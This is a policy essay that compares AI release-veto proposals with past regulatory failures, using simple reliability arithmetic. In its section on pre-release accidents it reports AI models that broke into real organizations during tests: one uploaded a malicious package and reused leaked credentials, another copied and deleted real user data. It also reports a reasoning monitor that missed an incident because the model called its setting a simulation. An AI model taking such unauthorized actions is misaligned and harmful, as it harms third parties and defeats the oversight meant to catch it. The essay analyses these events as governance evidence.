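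The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reported on the day of the signing that its scope and enforcement remained unclear. Companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had already committed to them. The signatories did agree that it might make sense to write the steps into law over time.

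Two weeks earlier, a coalition of advocacy groups had asked the Senate for considerably more in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The letter called for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and more examination of models before companies deploy them, including for internal use. Mandatory audits would close one gap in the accord, but they would create a veto point only if a bad result could stop a release.

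### What happens if nobody acts

Suppose an evaluator, an agency and a judge each recognize 80 percent of dangerous models and make their mistakes independently. If a company needs permission from all three, a dangerous model is released only when all three miss the danger, which happens for 0.8 percent of dangerous models.

Now suppose the company may release its model unless the evaluator raises an alarm, the agency acts on it and the judge agrees. All three recognize the danger 51.2 percent of the time, so 48.8 percent of dangerous models are released. Both laws have three stages of review and equally skilled reviewers, so counting the stages would not show that one law is stricter.

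The next table also gives the results for good models, assuming that each reviewer mistakes 20 percent of them for dangerous ones.

| Rule | Dangerous models released | Good models released |
|---|---|---|
| Three bodies must each permit the release | 0.8% | 51.2% |
| One body can stop the release by itself | 20% | 80% |
| Two bodies must both act to stop it | 36% | 96% |
| Three bodies must all act to stop it | 48.8% | 99.2% |

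These rules are the series and parallel arrangements described earlier, and those in the last two rows work as polyarchies. In the earlier release example, where one model in ten is dangerous and a dangerous release loses 100 times what a good one gains, the first rule is worth 0.38 per model and the last is worth −3.99.

Default release can be stricter than this. If any one of the three reviewers could stop a model alone, and all of them examined every model, only 0.8 percent of dangerous models would get out, the same share as if all three had to give permission. The two laws would differ only when a reviewer was late, short of staff or unaware of the model, because that reviewer's silence would count as approval under default release.

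Time limits can therefore weaken a review that looks strict. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposed framework based on mandatory testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's testing center. Under this framework, CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. The strength of the requirement would depend on how well CAISI could keep up with every new frontier model.

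Suppose an agency can block releases and, when fully staffed, lets out 20 percent of dangerous models and holds back 20 percent of good ones. Now suppose it finishes only half of its reviews on time. If an unfinished review counts as approval, 60 percent of dangerous models are released. If it counts as refusal, only 10 percent are released, but the agency also holds back 60 percent of good models. Companies have a reason to want a well-staffed agency only under the second rule, because they then have to wait for its answer.

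### One official with a veto: the FRONTIER Act

The most developed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House in July. LegiScan's tracking page, *US HB9925*, listed the bill in September as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

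Under the bill, the companies that spend the most on frontier models would have to register with the Commerce Department, publish a safety framework and follow it. An outside auditor would check each year whether each company had followed its framework. A company would register by filing a statement and paying a fee, and the bill gives officials no power to refuse registration on the ground that a model is dangerous. Developers would also have to publish a report on each new model by the time they release it.

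The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organization, an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. The rule would cover companies with more than $5 billion in revenue that spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The evaluator would see unredacted records and judge whether the company's safeguards kept catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. It would report at least every six months, so a company might release several models between reports.

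The evaluator could not block a model, but if it concluded that one posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's release, its further development or its use inside the company. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain causes, such as a model helping with a weapon or evading human control.

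The Secretary could stop a release without the evaluator's referral, a court order or the agreement of the department's own AI security chief. The bill fits neither of the two three-body patterns, because release is the default but one official could stop it. If the Secretary examined every model and recognized 80 percent of the dangerous ones, 20 percent of dangerous models would be released. If the Secretary acted only on referrals from an equally reliable evaluator, 36 percent would be released. The Secretary's power also covers smaller frontier developers, but they would not be required to have an evaluator who could make a referral.

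A first order could last up to 45 days. The company would have ten days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. After that, the Secretary could issue a final order for 90 days and renew it only on new findings. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists penalties of up to $10 million a day for violations.

Except for constitutional claims, a court could review only a final order, and could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The Secretary would already have blocked the model by then, and the order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. If the judge took months to decide, the model would therefore stay blocked as long as the Secretary kept renewing the order. If the law instead required a court order before a model could be blocked, the developer could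 release the model while the judge was deciding.

The bill uses different risk tests for evaluating a model and for suspending it. Evaluators ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but the Secretary can suspend a model only if the risk is present or impending. A model could therefore fail its evaluation without the Secretary being able to suspend it. The company would then have to say how it planned to respond to the evaluator's recommendations, and the evaluator would give an opinion on the plan. Later regulations would determine when a company must make a correction.

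In some cases, a court might also be able to stop such a model. A large developer would have to comply with its own published framework, and the Attorney General, or any state attorney general who had opted in to receive reports, could ask a court to enforce it. If the framework forbade releasing a model with certain abilities, an injunction might block its release. This route depends on the company having written a strict rule for itself, and on both an attorney general and a judge acting in time.

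The bill would also remove some existing ways to stop a model. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the grounds that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. States could not impose new obligations on developers in this area, such as requiring approval before release. If two agencies could each stop a model independently, only 4 percent of dangerous models would get through. But nobody has organized today's agencies to check each release, so in practice the bill might replace several powers that officials seldom use with one that somebody is responsible for using.

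The system would take time to start working. Officials would have 180 days to write the rules for evaluators, and once the first suitable evaluator was licensed, developers would have up to a year to hire one. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the bill does little to establish the office that would run the system. An understaffed office would be slow to issue licenses and warn the Secretary, and developers would release models in the meantime.

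### Two bodies that must both act: Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a bill under which the Commerce Department could not block a model itself and would have to ask a federal court to do so. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to the independent evaluators.

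Release is again the default, and now two bodies must both act to stop it. If each recognizes 80 percent of dangerous models, 36 percent are released. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would also require evaluators to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. The department could go to court without such a report. If it never did, the proposal would match the second pattern exactly, because all three bodies would have to act, and the share released would rise to 48.8 percent.

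The court would have to consider how blocking an AI model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft didn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. In the theoretical model, an instruction to consider the harm from blocking raises the judge's cut-off for stopping a release, so the judge would probably recognize fewer than 80 percent of dangerous cases. If the judge granted only half of the justified requests, 60 percent of dangerous models would be released.

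Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would keep other federal agencies from suspending a model. Hashim reports that it would also stop state legislatures and courts from doing so on grounds of catastrophic risk. He therefore argues that it might make a dangerous model harder to block than it is now. He also found improvements over the FRONTIER Act, including better provisions on company security and on models that escape their developer's containment.

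The two proposals also differ in who may evaluate a model. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Foundation for American Innovation expects competition to work better under the FRONTIER Act because evaluators could lose their licenses for shoddy work. Developers choose and pay the evaluators under both proposals, so a license helps only if officials are willing to revoke it. The FRONTIER Act would also protect licensed evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over disasters caused by models they had assessed, so the threat of losing a license matters even more.

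Anthropic responded to the criticism by saying that the part that overrides state laws was "not precise enough" and promising to rewrite it. It also suggested that later proposals would deal with some other objections.

### Proposals that could go either way

In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune was negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that the negotiators wanted to let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. They hadn't settled how much power the government would have.

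The bill would resemble the FRONTIER Act if the government could block a model and the company then had to sue, or Anthropic's draft if the government needed a court's permission first. With the same reviewers, this choice could change the share of dangerous models released from about 20 percent to 36 percent.

The senators were also discussing a duty of care, which would make developers take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophes. Three days later, Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the Secretary of Commerce could demand proof of these steps and send government auditors to test products. These powers could reveal problems before a release, but they would not include the power to block it. Trump suggested that he wouldn't sign a new AI law, because existing powers were sufficient. By the end of the month the talks had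 stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November election.

Another approach, proposed by Senator Mark Warner, is to give the government access to a model before the public. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, his Secure AI Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before release. His later plan for an AI Safety Board would extend the period to 45 days. Early access gives reviewers information and time to use whatever powers they have. But if a company only has to wait, it can release its model when the 45 days end. A safety board can veto a release only if the company also needs its consent, or if the board can order the company to keep waiting.

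A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would bar anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without complying with the rules of a federal testing program. Violators would face fines of $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's summary of the bill, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. A company that refused testing could therefore no longer deploy by default. However, a rule that a company can satisfy by taking part in a test, without having to pass it, does not by itself stop a dangerous model.

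The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September, is the proposal that moves furthest from default release. According to their summary, it would ban superintelligent systems outright and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was running and had established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. MeriTalk describes the regulator as a cabinet-level agency.

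The law would reject every superintelligence candidate without review. For other advanced models, the pause would stay in place if the government did nothing. If the regulator then issued permits for individual models, it would be a single reviewer whose consent every company needed. It would let through 20 percent of dangerous models, the same share as a Secretary of Commerce who examined every model and could stop it alone. The ban's advantage over the FRONTIER Act would therefore come from what happens when the regulator is slow or absent, unless the regulator's review required approval at each of several stages.

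| Proposal | If officials do nothing | Who must act to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Model goes out | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review afterwards |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Model goes out | The Commerce Department and a federal judge |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks | Model goes out | The government, perhaps with a judge |
| Warner's Secure AI Act | Model goes out after 21 days | Early access alone stops nothing |
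| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Model goes out if the company has followed the testing rules | A failed test may not be enough |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban or pause continues | Nobody |

Most of these proposals allow release by default and differ in how many officials must agree to interfere with a release. None requires three separate bodies to approve each release.

### When later reviewers see earlier findings

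The figures so far assume that each body judges independently. In practice, an agency would read the evaluator's report, and a judge would read both the report and the agency's reasons. Later reviewers would therefore tend to agree with earlier ones.

This agreement has opposite effects under the two defaults. Suppose again that all three bodies share a single verdict in 30 percent of cases and judge independently in the rest. If all three must permit a release, the share of dangerous models released rises from 0.8 to 6.6 percent. If all three must act to stop it, the share falls from 48.8 to 40.2 percent, because when one body recognizes the danger, the others now more often recognize it too. If the bodies always agree, the share is 20 percent under either rule, and the default matters only if somebody fails to act.

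Courts that defer to an agency stop more dangerous releases, but also more good ones. Suppose an agency recognizes 80 percent of dangerous models and mistakes 20 percent of good models for dangerous ones. If a judge upholds 95 percent of its orders, whether or not they are justified, 24 percent of dangerous models are released and 19 percent of good models are blocked. If the judge instead decides independently and is as accurate as the agency, 36 percent of dangerous models are released and 4 percent of good models are blocked. The requirement in Anthropic's draft that courts decide without deference protects companies from mistaken orders but makes justified orders harder to get.

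If the agency and the judge know only what the evaluator tells them, they can't stop a dangerous model that the evaluator missed under default release. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this problem, because the Secretary could act without a referral and the department's AI security chief could order additional assessments. The auditors discussed in the Senate talks would also give the government its own evidence if they ran tests that the company's evaluator hadn't.

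### The case for releasing by default

Permission rules block many good models. In the example above, requiring three bodies to agree keeps nearly half of all good models unreleased, and would-be users lose the benefits. Default release, which lets a model out unless all three bodies act to stop it, does better if dangerous models are rare enough. When a dangerous release loses 100 times what a good one gains, the two rules break even if about one model in 100 is dangerous. If only one in 1,000 is dangerous, default release is worth an average of 0.94 per model, counting the gain from a good release as 1, while requiring all three bodies to give permission is worth 0.51.

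Nobody knows which side of that line frontier models are on. In the release example, one model in ten is dangerous before any review. The company's own staff would reduce this to one in 37, which is still too many for default release to be the better policy. Someone who thinks companies rarely train a catastrophic model, or almost always notice when they have, could reasonably disagree. The line also depends on the stakes. If a dangerous release would lose 10,000 times what a good one gains, default release is better only when fewer than about one model in 10,000 is dangerous.

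A waiting period of 21 or 45 days also delays every model, including the great majority that nobody objects to, whereas an emergency order delays only the model it targets. If a new model is better at finding security flaws or diagnosing illness, people go without that help in the meantime. A permission rule can favor large companies, which can afford to pay lawyers and hold back finished models while they wait for approval.

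The most serious argument is that an official who can refuse any release could abuse that power to punish a company for its politics or protect a rival. In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, Frazier (2026) criticized the June export controls as an arbitrary use of power against a single company, Anthropic. The Pentagon had also labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, a federal judge paused the designation after Anthropic argued that it violated the First Amendment and procurement law. Hashim suspects that Anthropic's draft makes models hard to block because the company fears being targeted again.

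The judge's order shows that a court can check this kind of abuse. But she stepped in after the government had acted, so the case is no reason to require officials to win in court before blocking anything. A law could let them act at once and require them to justify the order within a short time. The FRONTIER Act does some of this. The Secretary would have to publish final orders with reasons, notify Congress within three days of any order, and lift each order once the danger had passed. A company under a baseless order could still wait up to 45 days to reach a judge, unless it had a constitutional claim, and the department that issued the order would run the first hearing.

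Allowing a release unless someone stops it is easier to defend when the model stays on the company's servers, because an emergency order can still shut off access to it but can't recover published weights. The FRONTIER Act treats a release of weights as a substantial change that may require a new report. A legislature worried about both abuse and catastrophe could go further and require permission to release weights, but not to release hosted models.

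## Do additional veto points prevent dangerous approvals?

Most of the release proposals would give an additional person or body the power to block a model's release. Regulators of spacecraft, medical devices, aircraft and drugs have decades of experience with such powers, and investigators have documented some of the failures in detail. None of these cases isolates the effect of an additional veto, because the systems also differed in other ways.

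### Four approvals for a shuttle launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas leaked through.

The Challenger launch had passed four levels of review in series. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the contractors first certified in writing that their parts were ready to fly. The launch then went through project managers at NASA's field centers, the shuttle program manager, and a senior official at headquarters. If four independent reviewers each missed 20 percent of dangerous faults, only 0.16 percent of those faults would get past all of them.

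But the top two levels didn't know what the lower ones knew. After O-ring damage on a 1985 flight, the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center placed a launch constraint on later flights, which meant the problem was serious enough to justify not launching. The project's manager then waived the constraint six times in a row without the top two levels hearing of it. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that the O-rings might fail in the cold. The company first recommended a delay, but its managers reversed that decision. A Marshall official decided not to tell the next level about the dispute.

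With the top two levels uninformed, 4 percent of dangerous faults would get through in the example, the same as with two reviewers.

NASA's safety staff might have provided another check, but nobody invited them to the discussion with Thiokol that night. The Presidential Commission found that Marshall's head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director who oversaw development of the shuttle hardware. At headquarters, one person spent a quarter of their time on this work for the shuttle, and another spent a tenth. Nobody had analyzed the trend in O-ring damage, although O-rings in this type of joint had been damaged on only one of the first nine flights and then on more than half of the next sixteen.

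In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993), the political scientist Larry Heimann extended Martin Landau's work on how redundancy can make government agencies more reliable. He built a theory that covers both kinds of error, which for a launch are flying when it is unsafe and staying on the ground when it is safe, and applied it to NASA before and after the accident. NASA was under heavy pressure to avoid the second error because it had promised more and more flights. As the flight rate rose, Marshall's safety workforce shrank.

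A rival explanation is that the people who understood the joint best misjudged it. The commission concluded that neither Thiokol's management nor Marshall's project managers thought the O-ring damage was a critical risk. If so, a fuller report to headquarters might have included their reassurance along with the data. The commission thought senior officials would very probably have refused to launch if they had known everything, but it reached that judgment after the accident.

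NASA later set up a separate safety office at headquarters. It lost one shuttle in the 110 flights after Challenger, compared with one in the first 25. The new office may explain part of the improvement, but NASA had also redesigned the joint. The second loss, of Columbia in 2003, followed a similar pattern. Foam had broken off the fuel tank on many earlier flights, and engineers had come to regard this as acceptable.

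### Many European certifiers, one American agency

A company that wants to sell a high-risk medical device in the European Union needs a certificate from a notified body, an organization that a national government has authorized to assess products. The EU has a polyarchy of certifiers, because there are dozens of these bodies and a certificate from any one of them lets the company sell the device throughout the EU. In the United States, only the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve the device.

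*Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) followed new heart, orthopedic and neurological devices that Europe approved between 2005 and 2010. Of the 309 devices, 206 had also won US approval, according to Fierce Biotech's *Devices first approved in EU more likely to encounter safety issues*. Safety alerts or recalls affected 27 percent of the devices that Europe approved first, compared with 14 percent of those that the United States approved first. After adjusting for other differences between the devices, Hwang and colleagues estimated that those approved first in Europe had 2.9 times the risk (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

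The model predicts this result when one approval out of many is enough, but the number of certifiers may not be the cause. The two systems also require different evidence. According to the trade magazine 24x7, Europe required only that a device perform as intended and be likely to be safe, and demanded clinical tests for only some high-risk devices. A single European agency applying that standard might have approved the same products. Timing could also matter, because a device that reaches Europe after US approval has already been tested in America and perhaps used in some American patients, so its makers have had a chance to fix early faults.

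Incentives are another possible cause. Manufacturers choose and pay their notified body. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* reports that one notified body refused to release clinical data because it was working on the manufacturer's behalf and considered the data commercially sensitive. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* describes researchers who asked the manufacturers of 192 withdrawn or recalled devices for details, including which body had approved them. Only four manufacturers supplied the information.

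To isolate the effect of having many certifiers, researchers would need to know how often a company refused by one certifier then got its certificate from another. Since 2021, EU rules have required manufacturers to tell a notified body about any earlier refusal. Sah and Stiglitz suggested labelling rejected candidates like this, and it should make shopping around less useful without reducing the number of certifiers.

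Europe's system also gave patients earlier access. *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* (Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister, 2014) found that Europe authorized new heart devices three to seven years before the United States did. Seven of the 27 devices it examined also had US approval. The other 20 could include good devices that Americans couldn't yet get, bad ones that US review kept off the market, and devices whose makers hadn't yet applied for US approval.

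Early approval may bring smaller benefits than these dates suggest. A researcher quoted in TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* thought that European doctors were waiting for the results of American trials before recommending new devices. If so, the doctors acted as another reviewer after approval, relying on evidence that existed because the FDA had demanded it.

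### Many approvals, one examination

Regulators around the world had approved Boeing's 737 MAX before one crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single sensor was giving false readings.

The successive checks on a new airliner can depend on one another. The manufacturer tests the aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it, and each foreign regulator decides whether to admit it. For the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA delegated much of its work to Boeing's own employees, and foreign regulators relied heavily on the FAA's certificate. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign aviation authorities, concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, an automated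 flight-control function on the MAX, to independently assess Boeing's plans for certifying it.

Suppose the first regulator passes 20 percent of dangerous designs and nine others accept its verdict. A dangerous design then has a 20 percent chance of approval in all ten countries. If all ten regulators instead examined the design independently and with equal skill, there would be an 89 percent chance that at least one approved it, but on average only two would approve it. Separate national regulators can't reliably keep a dangerous product out of every country, but they can limit how far it spreads. The same would be true of a hosted AI model, but not of published weights.

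In *When Failure is an Option*, Downer (2009) argued that ideas about redundancy shape how aviation regulators assess all complex technical systems. A second regulator who accepts the first one's findings doesn't offer the protection of a second engine, which usually keeps running when the first one stops.

The foreign regulators were more useful once they used their own judgment. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and the European Union did so a day later, both before the FAA. European officials then reviewed the redesigned aircraft themselves before letting it fly again.

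Delegation was probably not the only cause. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The FAA might have missed what they concealed even if it had done more of the work itself. It had also relied on manufacturers' employees for decades, during which fatal airline accidents became much rarer. Delegation may work tolerably well but fail badly when a company is not open about a design.

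### What refusal and delay cost

The strongest historical argument for a veto over new drugs comes from thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies around 1960. American law then allowed default release, meaning a company could sell a new drug if the FDA raised no objection within a set period. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the period each time. The drug never went on general sale in the United States. In 1962 Congress required the FDA's positive approval for every new drug, along with proof that the drug worked.

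The number of new drugs introduced each year then fell by more than half. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that patients lost much more from the missing drugs than they gained from protection against useless ones. But the decline had begun before the law passed, and other countries also saw fewer new drugs, so the law explains only part of the decline.

The harm from delay is easier to estimate, because researchers can see which drugs eventually arrived. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use the money to review applications faster. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that the earlier access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life. This excludes harm from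 drugs that stayed on the market. Even so, the comparison suggests that slow review had been causing many deaths.

The FDA kept its veto throughout and became faster mainly by hiring more reviewers. This suggests that lawmakers worried about delay should look at an agency's staffing before they remove its veto. A single agency isn't always slower, either. OrthoBuzz's *BMJ recently published two studies of interest to orthopaedists* (2016) pointed out that the FDA was faster than Europe for orthopedic devices in the study by Hwang and colleagues.

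The right degree of strictness also depends on what patients stand to lose. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) weighs the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a useful one. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the researchers calculated that regulators should accept roughly ten times the usual 2.5 percent chance of approving an ineffective drug.

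Wrongly rejecting an AI model often does less harm than wrongly rejecting a drug for a fatal cancer, because people can usually keep using an older model or switch to a competitor's. Some delays would still do serious harm, for example if the new model could find security flaws that criminals were about to exploit. Wrongly approving a model could do far more harm than approving a bad drug, because a bad drug mainly harms the people who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it.

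### Ten developers with three vetoes each

A drug maker must persuade the FDA, but AI companies have no common reviewer, so the industry is a polyarchy of hierarchies. In the earlier example, one company's three independent veto points each pass 20 percent of dangerous models, so together they pass 0.8 percent. But if ten such companies each train one dangerous model, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.992¹⁰, or 7.7 percent.

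A single outside body with a veto over all ten companies would add another reviewer in series. If it also passed 20 percent of dangerous models and its errors were independent of the companies', each dangerous model would have a 0.16 percent chance of approval, and the chance of at least one dangerous release would fall to 1.6 percent. The table shows how other assumptions change the result.

| Ten dangerous models, one from each company | Chance that at least one is released | With a common veto as well |
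|---|---|---|
| Every company has three independent vetoes | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| As above, but the common reviewer passes 80% of the dangerous models that reach it | 7.7% | 6.2% |
| In 30% of cases, a company's three reviewers share one verdict | 49% | 12% |
| Nine companies have three independent vetoes, but the tenth releases half of its dangerous models | 53% | 11% |

The first row would be the same if every company added its own fourth independent veto. A common reviewer does better in the last row because it also covers the company with the weakest reviews, which is the least likely to add a good veto voluntarily.

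The second row shows the result if the common reviewer has the same blind spots as the companies. Three people have already missed the faults in any dangerous model that reaches it, so those faults are probably unusually hard to find. A reviewer that runs the same tests as the companies might catch few of these models, even if it would have caught 80 percent of dangerous models that nobody had screened.

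The companies might also become less careful, as Sagan feared guards would when others are on duty. If each company responded to the common veto by dropping one of its own three vetoes, the chance of a dangerous release would return to 7.7 percent.

### What could go wrong with a single authority

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) offer the FAA, the FDA and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as templates for government approval of AI models. They think courts would probably allow such a system if Congress created it, but they warn that administrative procedure may be too slow for a technology that changes this quickly. The histories of the FAA and the FDA suggest other problems.

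An authority could come to depend on the companies it regulates. This would do more harm if the authority replaced existing reviews than if it added to them. If it approved whatever the companies wanted, the risk in the first row would return to 7.7 percent, the same as with no authority. If lawmakers had also stopped other bodies from blocking models, as some current American bills would, the public would have less protection than before the authority was created.

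Overlooking a danger is more serious when everyone relies on the body that overlooked it. Ten companies with separate reviewers are unlikely to all miss the same danger. If the companies came to treat a central authority's test as the definition of safety, they might stop looking for anything the test didn't cover, much as foreign regulators relied on the FAA's work on MCAS. An authority could reduce this risk by leaving companies responsible for harm from models it had approved, and by paying outside researchers to look for faults that its own tests miss.

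Political abuse of a veto also does more damage when one body decides for everyone. An unfair central authority can shut any company out of the market, but if companies review their own models, an unfair reviewer affects only one company's products.

### Accidents that happen before release

A release veto cannot prevent harm that happens before anyone asks for approval. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during the company's tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January.

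Anthropic gave a fuller account in September. In each test, built by an outside partner, the model had to break into a target machine and retrieve secret information. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copying user data in bulk and deleting records.

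All four incidents happened during tests that Anthropic regularly runs before a release, so even a board that judged every release correctly would have acted too late. One of the models was for internal research. To prevent such accidents, someone would need authority over how companies test and use models internally. Drug regulation provides a precedent, because American companies need the FDA's permission to test a new drug on people, well before they apply to sell it. An equivalent rule might require a company to show that a test environment is sealed off before it runs a capable model there without the usual safeguards.

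Better evidence could also have improved later release decisions. The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the incident, and a wider search covered 481 million. For seven months, anyone deciding whether to release a Claude model lacked a relevant warning that was in the company's own records. Anthropic also acknowledged that its usual pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

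Another veto based on those same checks would have added little. A reviewer who relies on a model's own account can repeat the model's mistake. For example, one of Anthropic's newer monitoring tools, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model kept describing its surroundings as a simulation, so the monitor detected no harm to anyone. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen did catch the behavior reliably when Anthropic tested them on it.

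Adding reviewers can even cause more accidents, since each one may want to test the model without safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test. The model took unauthorized actions online. If each tester had a 1 percent chance of causing such an incident, five testers would have a 4.9 percent chance of at least one. This is a reason for reviewers to share secure test facilities, although sharing them may also lead reviewers to make the same mistakes.

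Other failures appear only after release. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the coverage of a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. The company then revised its earlier assessment of the risk that its models would help with known chemical and biological weapons (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). A reviewer who approved a release assuming the classifier worked would have needed to keep checking it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue more generally in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that blocking one step toward a catastrophe helps only against the routes that pass through that step.

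### An outside review without a veto

METR's work on Anthropic shows what an outside reviewer can contribute without the power to refuse approval. The August report also covered how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, which could produce dangerous abilities before safety work can prepare for them. The public version said that research had become significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

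A doubling in the rate of progress matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase.

METR read a private version of Anthropic's report and other unpublished data. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),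 METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

The public report stated clearly that the company was below the cut-off, although the underlying estimate was uncertain and close to it. The reviewers in Sah and Stiglitz's model lose information in the same way when they pass on only a yes or a no. METR restored some of the information missing from the report because it could see the private figures and, unlike Anthropic, had no direct stake in the result.

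METR published its conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, because it might help other AI developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had occurred, so readers know that evidence is missing, but they cannot check whether METR interpreted it correctly. An official with a veto and the right to see the full record could check METR's interpretation.

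Anthropic did change its public position. In early November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it announced that it had, citing what it expected from future models. Outsiders can't tell whether METR's review influenced this change. A veto would not have stopped a dangerous release in this case, since METR agreed that the risk was low. The review was useful as an early warning, though such warnings are most useful when someone with the power to act pays attention to them.

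### When another veto is worth its cost

A new reviewer should be judged on the candidates that reach it, because earlier reviewers have already stopped the others. Suppose there are G good models for every dangerous one at that point. The new reviewer stops a share s of the dangerous models and blocks a share b of the good ones. If a dangerous release loses L times what a good one gains, the veto is worthwhile when

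```
s × L  >  b × G
```

In the earlier release example, L is 100, and 576 good models remain for every dangerous one after three independent vetoes. For each dangerous model remaining, a fourth reviewer with the usual skill prevents 80 in losses but blocks good models worth 115, so the fourth veto lowered the value in that example.

If the first three reviewers share a verdict in 30 percent of cases, only about 82 good models remain for each dangerous one. A fourth reviewer with independent evidence still prevents losses of 80 but now causes losses of only 16. Adding a veto is therefore much easier to justify when the existing reviewers rely on the same information and the new one doesn't.

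Only refusals that take effect count toward s. A reviewer who sees half of the models, refuses 80 percent of the dangerous ones among them and is overruled on half of those refusals stops 20 percent of dangerous models. Shuttle managers at the top two levels could refuse a launch but hadn't heard the warnings. METR had the evidence about Anthropic's research but no power over its releases. Giving an existing reviewer the information or authority it lacks may prevent more dangerous approvals than adding another reviewer.

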